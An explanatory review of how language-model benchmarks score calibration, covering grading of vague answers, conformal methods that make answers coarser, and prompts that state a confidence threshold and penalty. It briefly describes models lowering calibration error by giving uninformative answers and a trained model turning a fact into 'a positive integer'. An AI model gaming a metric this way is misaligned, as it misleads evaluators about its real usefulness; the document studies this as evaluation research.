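Grading rules can also be too lenient with answers that are true but convey almost no information. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) changed SimpleQA's grading prompt so that it would not penalize general answers. The new prompt accepts "Something" when the reference answer is "Lion", and "Somebody wrote it" when the question asks for the author of *The Great Gatsby*. A model that gave such answers to every question with 100% confidence would be perfectly calibrated but useless. GRANOLA QA is less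 vulnerable to this problem because an answer has to match one of the listed levels of detail, and the researchers tried to remove trivial levels. A benchmark that accepts coarse answers needs to report informativeness alongside calibration error, because models can reduce calibration error by giving less informative answers.

### A confidence for each level

A benchmark could also ask for a confidence at every level, which removes the need to choose a level. For a birth date, the model might give 5% for the day, 15% for the month and 90% for the year. Each is a forecast of a different event, so the harness can compute a calibration error or a Brier score for each level without any λ. To be consistent, the confidences can't fall as the answer gets coarser, because an answer that is right about the day is also right about the year.

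Goren and colleagues use confidences of this kind to edit long texts. Their method splits a response into single claims and asks the model for its confidence in each. For a doubtful claim, the model writes a series of coarser versions, such as "born in Warsaw, Poland", "born in Poland" and "born in Europe", and gives a confidence for each one. The method keeps the most specific version whose confidence is above a chosen threshold. The researchers checked 582 of these versions by hand and found that 96.2% were less specific than the version before and followed from it.

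On biographies, replacing doubtful claims with less specific ones instead of deleting them reduced the error rate, averaged over all amounts of retained information, by 21%, and by 36% for GPT-5.2. The method works because the confidences separate correct claims from incorrect ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.74 for one of the models, gpt-oss-120b.

Good sorting doesn't make the confidences calibrated, and some of the printed examples suggest that they are far too high. In a small Qwen model's biography of the American football player Darrius Heyward-Bey, every version kept had a stated confidence above 95%, so if the confidences were calibrated, no more than about 5% of the claims would be wrong. The fact-checking software found no support for 46% of the claims in the edited text. A few selected examples can't establish an overall rate.

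The fact-checker explains only a small part of this. It looks for evidence in Wikipedia and counts a claim as unsupported if it finds none, so it can reject true claims that Wikipedia doesn't mention. In a hand check of 500 claims, it rejected 9.5% of the true ones, and the published figures imply that it accepted about 9% of the false ones. With those error rates, a model that was right 90% of the time and gave 90% confidence would appear overconfident by nearly 8 percentage points.

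### Vaguer answers with a guarantee

Epstein and colleagues used conformal prediction to widen numeric intervals that were too narrow. Jiang and colleagues applied it to words. They had Llama 3 8B answer each SimpleQA question 100 times, then had GPT-4o write progressively vaguer statements to cover more of those responses.

The method starts with the most common answer and adds the ones most similar to it. If the model's most common answer for the date of Brexit is 2020 and its other answers are 2016 and 2019, the method adds 2019 first, even if 2016 is more frequent, because a statement covering 2019 and 2020 can be more precise than one covering 2016 and 2020. The researchers used half of the questions to determine what share of the 100 responses a statement has to cover to reach a target accuracy. On the other half, accuracy stayed within the guaranteed range and close to its lower limit,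 so the answers were hardly vaguer than they needed to be. The method also worked on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

Asking the model to be less specific did not work as well. The model tended to replace every name with "someone" or "something", whatever the target.

The guarantee has three limits. First, it holds on average over similar questions, not for each answer. Second, it applies to the verdicts of the same grader that accepts "Something" for "Lion". Third, it doesn't set a minimum for how much information an answer must contain. When Jiang and colleagues trained a model to rewrite claims in this way and asked for high confidence, the model changed a cricketer's ten one-day internationals to "a positive integer". It also replaced a birth date with a statement that no information about the date was available, which is a different claim rather than a vaguer one.

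Goren and colleagues choose their confidence threshold in a similar way, and the error rates on new prompts were close to the target on average but varied somewhat between runs. Huang and colleagues try many pairs of thresholds on one sample and keep the best pair that passes a statistical test. Because a pair can pass by luck when there are many candidates, they make a weaker claim, calling the result a conservative rule rather than a full guarantee.

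### Thresholds in the question

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes leaving the grading rule strict but telling the model when to answer. The prompt asks for an answer only if the model is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). If an answer has a probability *b* of being right, its expected score is

$$b - (1-b)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

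This is above zero exactly when *b* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and with *t* = 0.9 it is 9. For *t* = 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, answering would be worthwhile at any confidence above 67%.

The proposal is unusual because the test states the threshold. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model does best under some penalties and a bold one under others. With a stated threshold, one model can do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers. The paper calls this behavioural calibration. Researchers can test it by comparing right and wrong answers across thresholds, without asking the model for a probability.

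*Check The Scoreboard* (2026), a comparison of scoring schemes for multiple-choice tests, includes a variant in which the model picks one of three confidence levels. Depending on the level, a right answer earns 1, 2 or 3 marks, and a wrong one loses 0, 2 or 6. The best choice is the lowest level if the chance of being right is below 67%, the middle level if it is between 67% and 80%, and the top level if it is higher. The harness can then check whether the share of right answers at each level falls within that level's range.

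Even with a stated confidence threshold, a model's best answer depends on how specific the benchmark requires answers to be. Suppose the threshold *t* is 75%, and a model is 95% sure that someone's birthday is in autumn but only 3% sure of the day. If the only reference answer is a date, the model should decline. If the harness accepts coarser answers, the model should write "autumn". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* defines behavioural calibration as giving the most useful response in which the model is at least *t* confident, which fits the second case better. To reward that behaviour, a benchmark would need both a stated threshold and reference answers at several levels of detail.

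The harness's mistakes also affect scores much more when the threshold is high. Suppose 95% of a model's answers are right and *t* is 0.9. Its true average score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.50. If the harness wrongly rejects 5% of the right answers, only 90.25% count as right and the score falls to 0.025, barely better than declining every question. Under ordinary accuracy, the same rejections would lower the score by less than 5 points out of 100.

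### What benchmarks have adopted

Penalties for wrong answers are common in human exams. India's engineering and medical entrance tests have used them, as have earlier versions of the American SAT. AI benchmarks have been slower to adopt them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025, including MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a model to rate responses on a scale.

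Kalai, Nachum and colleagues have since published the proposal in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They again argue that tests of accuracy reward guessing, and now call a test "open rubric" if it states its penalties. They recommend open-rubric versions of existing benchmarks because separate hallucination tests rarely make it onto leaderboards.

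Some current benchmarks come close to this. The net score in AA-Omniscience corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%, and its "partially correct" grade adds a second level of granularity but earns no points. Epoch AI tells models that SimpleQA Verified has no penalty for errors, which amounts to stating a threshold of zero.

Stated thresholds have so far been used more in research. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) puts the penalty in the prompt and also asks the model for its confidence, to check whether it declines when its stated confidence is too low to justify answering. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) tries to train one model to follow any threshold. It reports that in an earlier attempt, which varied the threshold at random during training, the model had trouble learning a consistent strategy.

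Multi-level reference answers have also remained mainly a research tool. Goren and colleagues use as baselines both DRAG and a prompt from the GRANOLA paper that instructs the model to answer at a level of detail that fits its uncertainty. With PaLM 2, that prompt had also produced many more coarse answers than ordinary decoding. Multi-level scoring requires a checked list of answers for every question, while adding a threshold to an existing benchmark requires only one sentence in the prompt and a new scoring formula.
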